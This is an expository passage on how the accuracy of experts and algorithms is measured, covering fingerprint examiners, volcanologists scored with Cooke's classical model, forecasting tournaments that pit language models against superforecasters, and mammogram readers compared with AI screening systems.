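According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. This rewards examiners for avoiding decisions. One participant in the 2011 study never wrongly excluded a matching pair, but identified only 16% of them and excluded only 5% of the non-matching pairs. But counting every inconclusive answer as an error would penalize examiners for correctly reporting that some smudges can't support a conclusion.

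Because the prints come from volunteers, researchers know whose finger made each one, but not whether it contained enough detail for an examiner to tell. The best available evidence on that is what other examiners decided about the same pair. Ulery and colleagues found that in 23% of decisions on matching pairs, an examiner did not make an identification that at least one other examiner made. In 4.8%, most of the other examiners made it. These decisions are much better candidates for criticism than inconclusive answers in general.

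PCAST overstates the share of matching pairs that examiners in the 2011 study correctly identified. It gives 92.5%, which is 100% minus the 7.5% they wrongly excluded, so it counts every inconclusive answer as an identification. The study's other figures imply that examiners identified about 61%.

PCAST's preference for definite conclusions makes sense for a juror who has just heard an identification, because an inconclusive answer would rarely have been presented in court as evidence against the defendant. A laboratory manager also needs to know about the inconclusive answers, since an examiner who seldom reaches a conclusion leaves crimes unsolved and may fail to clear a suspect.

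### Announced tests and the Houston experiment

Critics object that announced tests are too easy and that people behave differently when they take them. PCAST complained in its discussion of DNA analysis that no rule specified how difficult a proficiency test had to be. The best evidence on how people behave during announced tests comes from medical laboratories. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control in which most laboratories had perfect scores on announced tests but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on blind ones. For the announced tests, laboratories had assigned their most experienced staff, repeated the analyses or sent samples elsewhere.

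Fingerprint laboratories may not behave the same way, but their announced tests can't rule out that they do. The black-box studies partly share this weakness, because participants knew researchers were scoring them. Ulery and colleagues agreed that an unannounced study would be ideal, but thought it might be infeasible where laboratories handle physical evidence.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, showed that blind testing could be done. When the centre (2016) extended it to fingerprints, it stated that analysts in every US crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test. Its quality staff, who do no casework, recruit five volunteers at a time and record their fingerprints. The sheriff's office lets the staff load the prints into the regional fingerprint database (AFIS) under false names. The volunteers then handle everyday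 objects such as sunglasses, hats and knives. The objects go to the police property room with genuine case numbers, and a cooperating police officer lets the staff use his or her name on the request for analysis.

Examiners know that some cases are tests but not which ones. By the end of 2018 they had completed 141 blind fingerprint samples and recognised four as tests. One staff member identified a test from the position of the prints, remarking that "no one holds a crowbar like this". The director pays $10 in coffee vouchers to anyone who correctly reports a fake and collects $1 for a wrong guess, which gives staff a reason to explain how they knew.

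The law review article reports that examiners completed all 141 samples successfully. Their results look worse when their final answers are scored against the known sources. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, analysed 376 prints from 144 blind cases. A 2025 summary of the study by CSAFE, a forensic research centre based at Iowa State University, reports no false identifications. But examiners concluded that 41% of the prints had no match, even though the volunteers' prints were in the database.

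Most of these misses occurred because AFIS didn't return the right person. It listed the right person among its top ten candidates for only 41.7% of the prints searched, compared with the 53.4% predicted from the prints' quality. When it did return the right person, examiners wrongly rejected the candidate only twice. An examiner who rejects ten wrong candidates has judged correctly, but the laboratory has still missed the match. A black-box study would never have found this problem, because examiners in such a study are given the candidate. Because AFIS often fails to return the right person, "no match found" is weak evidence that a person isn't in the database.

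Examiners reached the correct conclusion on 68% of the prints whose quality a software tool rated good and on 31% of those it rated worst. A single error rate for all fingerprints hides this difference, so a court would learn more from the error rate for prints about as difficult as the one in its case.

Houston's examiners made no false identifications in 376 prints. This is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, well above the rate in either large black-box study. The result also comes from a single, unusually careful laboratory, where case managers keep examiners away from detectives and from many details of the investigation.

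### How the candidate list influences the examiner

AFIS also affects how examiners judge the candidates it finds, because they respond to a candidate's place on the list as well as to the print itself. Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* reports research in which the researchers changed the order of candidates before examiners saw them, so that the true match could appear high or low on the list. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts that examiners in this research spent more time on whichever print came first. They were also more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

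Examiners have good reason to give the first candidate extra attention, because when AFIS finds the right person, that person is usually at the top of the list. But the examiner's conclusion then partly repeats the AFIS ranking, while a court may take it as a separate opinion. This influence of the ranking is a mild form of automation bias, and an examiner may not notice it.

After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, the FBI searched its database for a latent print that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The candidates included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. FBI examiners mistakenly identified the print as his, and the authorities held him for about two weeks. Spanish police then matched the print to another man, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

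Mayfield's print did resemble the latent, which is a danger of searching millions of people for the closest match. But the US Justice Department's inspector general also found that examiners, after seeing several similarities, had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print and begun to find its features in the blurred latent. Colleagues who verified the identification already knew the first examiner's conclusion. An FBI committee later recommended research on examiners' accuracy, and the 2011 black-box study followed five years later, according to the National Institute of Justice.

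One remedy is for examiners to record what they see in the latent before they look at any candidate. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes such a system, which withholds the candidates' names and shows examiners an exemplar only after they finish analysing the latent. The operators are also considering hiding the machine's similarity scores and shuffling the candidate list, but they want more research first. Medical researchers have tested a related idea in trials that vary whether the doctor's opinion or the machine's result comes first.

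If an examiner records the analysis before viewing the candidate print, a reviewer can see which features the examiner added afterwards and treat those with more suspicion. Recording the analysis first does not reduce the similarity between prints from different people.

Another safeguard is blind verification, in which a second examiner compares the prints without knowing the first one's conclusion. The verifier has to receive a mixture of identifications, exclusions and inconclusive results, or else they could infer the first examiner's conclusion from being asked to verify it. In both large studies, no two examiners made the same false identification, so blind verification would probably catch most false identifications.

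The US Justice Department has proposed multiplying the error rates of two examiners to find the chance that both make the same mistake. PCAST rejected this because some prints are likely to mislead everyone. In the 2011 study, multiplication predicts that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%. On one badly distorted pair, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the match.

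### Pairing a face examiner with an algorithm

If two examiners tend to make the same mistakes, an algorithm might be a better partner than a second examiner. Phillips and colleagues tested this in 2018 with photographs of faces. Their 184 participants, who included professional face examiners and untrained students, rated how likely two photographs were to show the same person. The researchers then averaged the ratings of different people, or of a person and an algorithm. One professional examiner combined with a top algorithm was more accurate than several examiners combined, according to Security Intelligence's *Study Reveals Benefits of Human-Machine Collaboration in Face Identification*.

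This is good evidence that examiners and the algorithm complement each other, but the examiners rated the photographs without seeing the algorithm's score, and the researchers combined the two afterwards. An examiner who works from a ranked candidate list has already seen the algorithm's output, so the two judgements are less independent and averaging them may help less. An agency that wants the benefit should collect the examiner's rating before showing the algorithm's output, then combine the two with a formula.

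The result also depends on the algorithms of the time. The best one in the experiment, from 2017, did better than the typical professional examiner. Later in 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best algorithm failed in 0.2% of searches of a large database of good-quality photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. Searching a database is a different task from comparing two difficult photographs, so these figures don't show how the 2018 experiment would turn out now. But as an algorithm improves, it leaves fewer errors for an examiner to correct, and a simple average still gives the examiner's mistakes half the weight.

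## Volcanologists and forecasters: scoring stated probabilities

Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints from known sources, but they can't stage eruptions to test volcanologists. Officials still have to decide whether to evacuate towns near an active volcano, so they ask scientists how likely an eruption is. Suppose one scientist puts the chance at 5% a year and another puts it at 10%. The probability of ten years without an eruption is about 60% if the first scientist is right and about 35% if the second is. Even waiting a decade would therefore do little to show which estimate is better, and the officials need one within the week.

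Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting such probabilities from experts. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in a 1975 study of reactor safety. The Commission found that its experts disagreed widely, which left the question of whose numbers to use.

Analysts can't score an expert's forecast of the eruption, but they can score the expert's answers to other questions from the same field, as Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Cooke's method, called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on these questions. More than a hundred panels have used it, on subjects from nuclear safety to food-borne disease, and the volcano observatory on the Caribbean island of Montserrat has run a long programme of elicitations.

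### The calibration score

The expert answers each question with three numbers. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. A test question might ask how many small earthquakes a volcano's instruments recorded in a certain month, where the analyst knows the count and the expert does not. An expert who answers 200, 500 and 1,100 is 90% sure that the count was between 200 and 1,100.

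The three numbers create four intervals. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score measures how well the answers fit this pattern. In slightly different notation from that of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, it is:

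C = P(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

Here N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the expected share of answers in interval k, and sₖ is the observed share. The sum is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing. χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to 1. If the expert were perfectly calibrated, 2N times the sum would roughly follow this variable's distribution. The score is therefore the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better, unlike with the Brier score.

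Suppose a cautious volcanologist and a bold one each answer ten test questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Cautious: answers | Cautious: s ln(s/p) | Bold: answers | Bold: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 5% | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 45% | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 45% | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
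| Above the 95% value | 5% | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Sum | 100% | 10 | 0.044 | 10 | 0.751 |

Multiplying the sums by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89 for the cautious expert and 15.0 for the bold one. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so the cautious expert scores 0.83. This is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer interval. Six of the ten answers fell outside the bold expert's 90% ranges. The same chi-square variable exceeds 15.0 only about 0.2% of the time, so the bold expert scores 0.002.

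The score also penalises experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. Suppose nine answers fall between an expert's 50% and 95% values and one falls above the 95% value. The expert's 90% ranges contained the answer nine times out of ten, as they should, but the score is only 0.003 because every answer was higher than the expert's middle estimate.

### Information, the cut-off and the weights

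Very wide ranges are a cheap way to avoid surprises. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the middle estimate, still scores 0.55. (With fifty questions and the same pattern, the score drops to about 0.015.) Cooke therefore added a score for how much an expert's ranges narrow things down:

I = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the question's whole range that interval k covers. The analyst sets this range wide enough to include every expert's numbers and the true answer, then adds 10% at each end. If the whole range is 0 to 100, a cautious expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 gets an information score of 0.23, and a bold expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15.

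An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Software tries different cut-offs, scores the panel's forecast at each one as if it came from one more expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the panel the highest C × I.

If the two volcanologists' answers were typical of all ten questions, the cautious one would score 0.83 × 0.23, or about 0.19, and the bold one 0.002. Even without a cut-off, the cautious expert would receive 99% of the weight. The scoring is designed to favour calibration. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving precise answers.

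Colson and Cooke describe a study in which Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine specialists how much damage invasive species had done after arriving in the Great Lakes on ships. The 13 test questions were about 2006 figures, such as the size of the commercial fish catch, that government agencies published only after the interviews. Calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. On the questions the study was meant to answer, the best-calibrated specialist gave the widest ranges and the worst-calibrated gave the narrowest.

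The cut-off left only two of the nine experts with any weight. Together they had a calibration score of 0.93, while an equal-weight average of all nine scored 0.04. The two methods gave similar central estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

Poor scores are common. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. If all the experts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, about 304 would have scored above 0.05. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with publications and years of experience but not with performance.

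### Testing the weights on new questions

Analysts choose the weights to do well on the test questions, so doing well on those same questions proves little. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an early review in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. It also objects that the review used Cooke's own scores to judge Cooke's method.

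In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) avoided scoring panels on the same questions used to set their weights. For each of the 33 later studies, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest, then repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to set the weights on eight and test them on two. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used for both setting weights and scoring. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in a thousand.

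The weighted panel's advantage also shrank on held-out questions. Its combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight panel's on the original questions and 1.4 times on the held-out ones. The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges, which made the weighted panels about twice as informative. Their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high as those of the equal-weight panels. Officials who most fear an event outside every stated range might reasonably choose the equal-weight average and accept its wider ranges.

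In the worst case, a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did much better than equal weights on the original questions but less than half as well on held-out ones. Colson and Cooke suggest running this held-out check within each study and considering equal weights when performance weights fail it. That seems wise, since none of the design features they examined, including the number of experts or questions, predicted which studies would fail.

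Eggstaff and colleagues partly answered the complaint that the method is judged by its own scores. They measured which panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth, a measure that Cooke's weights don't use. The weighted panel was closer in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions come from splitting the same few dozen studies in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but they still favour the weighted panel.

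### Objections to the test questions

The most serious doubt is whether skill on the test questions carries over to the target questions. Researchers have almost no direct evidence on this, because clients ask experts when the data are missing. They later obtained true values for the target questions in only 2 of the 45 early studies and in none of the 33 later ones.

The indirect evidence supports Cooke as long as the test questions are close to the job. In the 1988 work, teachers at a technical school did much better than students on questions from their field, but no better on almanac questions such as the population of a city. Analysts therefore look for unpublished data or forthcoming reports to use for test questions. But no set of test questions can rule out that a volcanologist who is good at estimating last month's earthquakes could still be poor at judging an eruption unlike any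 on record.

Panels also use few questions, most often ten. An expert with the typical overconfidence that Larrick and Feiler report would give 90% ranges that miss about three of ten answers. A well-calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time, so three misses are weak evidence of overconfidence. Four or more would be fairly strong evidence, but the overconfident expert would miss that many only about 35% of the time. Ten questions can therefore expose very poor calibration but will often fail to detect typical overconfidence.

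Robert Clemen first asked how the weights would do on new questions. He removed one question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Later researchers who applied this approach to more studies got conflicting results. Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights. In his example, two experts put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance.

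The example shows a bias in Clemen's test, but it also shows how much a single answer can change the weights, which is a problem for anyone using them. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, and they found that weights became fairly stable only once about 70% of the questions were used.

The newest objection is that the answers to test questions often share a cause. If several questions concern fish catches in the same year and a disease kills fish everywhere, even a perfectly calibrated expert's estimates will all be too high. Calleo shows that the classical score counts this one surprise as several failures. In simulations with related questions, it gave scores below 0.05 to as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when the figure should have been 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo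 estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

A simple correction is to count fewer questions. If the bold volcanologist's ten questions counted as only five, the score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, which is no longer strong evidence of bad calibration. Some of the 233 experts who scored below 0.05 may therefore have been better calibrated than their scores indicated. The worst scores would still be low after the correction. Analysts can avoid part of the problem by choosing questions from different years, places and types of measurement.

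### Forecasting tournaments

Political and economic questions often have answers within months, so forecasters can build a record on the kind of question their clients ask. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of these questions. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. They recruited thousands of volunteers online and scored everyone's probabilities with the Brier score. Each year they selected roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them into teams together.

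Some forecasters reach the top 2% in a given year through luck, so their results the next year are a better test of skill. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Working in teams with other superforecasters may explain part of this. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

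Colson and Cooke point out that selecting superforecasters amounts to giving 98% of participants a weight of zero, and they see the project's success as support for weighting by performance. But they object to adding up Brier scores question by question. Someone who gives every toss of an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 or 100 times in 100 tosses. The objection matters less in a tournament, because everyone answers the same questions, and a rival who notices that the coin always lands heads will score much better.

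The tournament's results have limits that matter for volcanic forecasts. The organisers chose questions that would resolve within a year and for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. The results therefore don't conflict with Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-term political forecasts. They also provide little evidence about who can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

### Language models against skilled forecasters

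Questions about future events are a good test for language models, which can't have seen the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock heads, runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

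They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

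Epoch AI, a research group, explains that ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the columnist Tim Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for the general public and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning.

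The human scores are the weak part of the comparison, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round of human forecasts.

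Another weakness of ForecastBench is that forecasters receive the market's price with each question taken from a prediction market, so they could score very well by copying it, without using any judgement. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price, while 442 had done worse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a clear superforecaster lead on these questions in April 2026, 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked higher than the superforecasters, but this need not reflect better judgement.

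The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better test of judgement. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each group's answers into a team forecast and scores the teams against each other. A score of zero means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

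| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The large lead they had in 2025 has gone, but this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side might have been somewhat better.

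Ranked individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of ten did in the summer. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place.

The top ten bots, chosen by past performance, scored −0.3 in the summer, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. This gap supports Cooke's argument for dropping poor performers. Researchers have begun to apply his method directly to machines. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used test questions to weight several language models. Simple averages did well when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights helped most when some were unreliable.

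### When to defer to a forecasting system

An analyst with no scored record now has little reason to override one of the best forecasting systems on a question about public events in the next few months. These systems perform about as well as forecasters selected from thousands through tournaments, and clearly better than the public. An organisation has to check which system it is using, because ordinary language models still scored below the public when Harford wrote. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, puts ordinary models about six months behind the specialised systems.

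When a person's record is as good as the machine's, averaging their probabilities is usually better than deferring to either. Suppose the person says a, the machine says b, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Then:

((a + b)/2 − x)² = ½(a − x)² + ½(b − x)² − ¼(a − b)²

The left side is the Brier score of the averaged forecast. The first two terms on the right are the average of the two separate scores, and the last term reduces the score when the forecasts differ. Lower scores are better. If the person forecasts 60%, the machine forecasts 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If two forecasters have equal long-run scores, their averaged forecast will therefore always score at least as well as either alone. As with the face examiners, the person has to answer before seeing the machine's number, or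 the improvement may disappear.

The case for deferring to AI systems is weaker on other kinds of question. Officials often need a conditional forecast, such as how many people will die if they evacuate now and how many if they wait. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Nobody has yet shown how well the systems forecast decades ahead. Both the systems and the best human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In mid-2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

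AI models have a large advantage where the evidence is public because they work fast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. A model can read election results in Amharic or watch Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. But it can't use readings from a gas sensor on a crater rim unless someone has put the data where it can find them.

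A volcanologist who has those readings has private information, and tournaments on public events don't measure how much it improves forecasts. An observatory could measure this by giving the volcanologist and the system the same test questions, recording their answers separately, and weighting them with Cooke's formula. The questions would have to be about measurements that nobody has published yet. A system with a search engine could look up older ones, and a high score would then not show how well it could forecast the next eruption.

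## Cancer screening: testing readers and machines, then monitoring skill

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one to healthy women every few years to find cancers before they cause symptoms, and a specialist reader decides which women to recall for more tests. Unlike a volcanologist, a reader can find out within a few years whether most of these decisions were right. A biopsy usually shows soon after a recall whether the woman has cancer. If the reader missed a cancer, it may cause symptoms before the woman's next screening or be found then.

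In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram. According to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, a further reading that decides whether to recall the woman. Others also send cases that both readers flagged. Arbitration is meant to prevent unnecessary recalls while missing few cancers.

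The second reader is often not independent. At four of the five British services in Kelly, Wilson and colleagues' *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Fingerprint laboratories try to prevent this through blind verification. Double reading still finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes twice as many readers, and Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Programmes therefore want to know whether software could replace one of the two readers.

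### PERFORMS

Measuring an individual reader's accuracy from everyday results is slow because few of the women screened have cancer. *Look how far we have come*, a review of reader training, reports 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries. British readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At that minimum, and at 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader sees about 40 cancers a year. A reader who catches 34 of them has a sensitivity of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. The programme also has to wait up to three years to learn about some misses.

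Britain therefore tests its readers on old cases with known results. Every reader in the national programme must take part in the scheme, called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Twice a year, readers receive 60 cases chosen to include many difficult cancers. They mark anything suspicious and rate it from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), where 3 or more means recall. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and a normal mammogram three years later confirms the healthy cases. One set contains about 32 breasts with cancer, about as many as a reader sees in ten months of ordinary work.

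The organisers can also design a set to address a particular weakness. In October 2021, when unnecessary recalls were increasing, they offered an optional set focused on features that don't need recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*, followed 317 readers who took the ordinary tests before and after this set, and found that the readers recalled significantly fewer cases afterwards.

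A test like this is useful only if people who do well on it also do well at work. In *The relationship between breast screening readers’ real-life performance and their associated performance*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018) mention a regional study that found a strong correlation between cancer detection in the test and in practice. The national evidence looks weaker. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) sorted 447 readers into four groups by their real detection and recall rates over three years. Readers with high sensitivity in practice had significantly higher test scores than readers with low sensitivity and low specificity. But the published statistics imply that the grouping accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. Chance variation in the real-life figures may explain some of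 that weakness. Even so, a PERFORMS score seems better suited to finding readers who need a closer look than to ranking everyone else.

### A commercial system against 1,258 readers

PERFORMS is also convenient for testing software because so many people have read the same cases. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system from Lunit on ten of its sets. Lunit funded the work but had no part in producing it. The sets came from 600 women, and the researchers scored each of their 1,200 breasts separately. Cancer was present in 318 of the breasts. The comparison group was 1,258 British readers who had taken at least one of the sets between 2012 and 2023.

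| | Average reader | System |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 79.2% | 87.4% |

At the developer's recommended threshold, the system caught about as many cancers as the average reader and raised far fewer false alarms. Because this compares the system only with the average, some readers may still have been better than it.

Taib and colleagues also checked whether readers and the system had marked the right spot, because a correct recall can be based on a wrong finding. In one breast, the system gave a 17 mm cancer a score of 7, below its recall threshold of 10, and gave 15 to an area behind the nipple that hardly any reader had marked. This counted as a success when scored by breast. In a clinic it might have led to a biopsy in the wrong place, although 91% of readers had found the cancer. Scoring by location lowered the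 area under the curve to 0.929 for the system and 0.851 for the readers, but the system still did better.

The system failed to locate 13 of the 328 cancers. These were hard for people too, and about 63% of readers missed the typical one or did not recall the patient. The remaining readers could have corrected the system, and such differences in errors make complementarity possible.

### What an enriched test can and cannot show

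An enriched test set, which has many added cancers, can show within weeks which of two readers is better at finding cancers in the same images. It also includes rare types that a reader might not otherwise see for years.

The test can't show how often the reader will be right at work. In the PERFORMS sets, 60% of the breasts that the average reader flagged contained cancer. If that reader kept the same sensitivity and specificity when screening 1,000 women, 8 of whom had cancer, they would recall about 213 women, and only 7 of those (3%) would have cancer. In practice, the first readers whom Kelly and colleagues studied recalled 5.5% of women and had a specificity of 95%, against 79% in the test. The test cases are harder, and readers who know that a set contains many cancers tend to recall more, which researchers call the laboratory effect. Software with a fixed threshold isn't subject to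 this effect, so comparing the two on test sets may make people look worse than they are.

The PERFORMS cases also lack a woman's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use to see what has changed. Real screening data suggest that having these images matters a great deal. In Kelly and colleagues' study, a Google system had its largest advantage over readers at women's first screening, when there were no earlier mammograms to compare. At that screening, the system would have recalled 7.1% of women, against 11.8% for the first reader, and it detected slightly more cancers. At later screenings, it recalled more women than the readers did.

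Readers know that PERFORMS is a test, so they may do better on it than in their everyday work, as with announced proficiency tests in forensic laboratories.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on what happens when readers use such a system comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with a program called Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure.

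The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without the program's marks on suspicious areas and then with them. The trial required radiologists to defer to the program by recalling the women in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

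The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. In the interim results, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Double reading |
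|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings. They matter because they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and because readers may have missed them. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore did not prove a reduction, since its results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

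The trial did meet its own target of non-inferiority. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload. The upper end of the confidence interval is just below 1.20. The results don't rule out an 18% increase, which matters for any programme that would not accept one.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI-supported reading therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen.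 Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway, and finding them earlier may help. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

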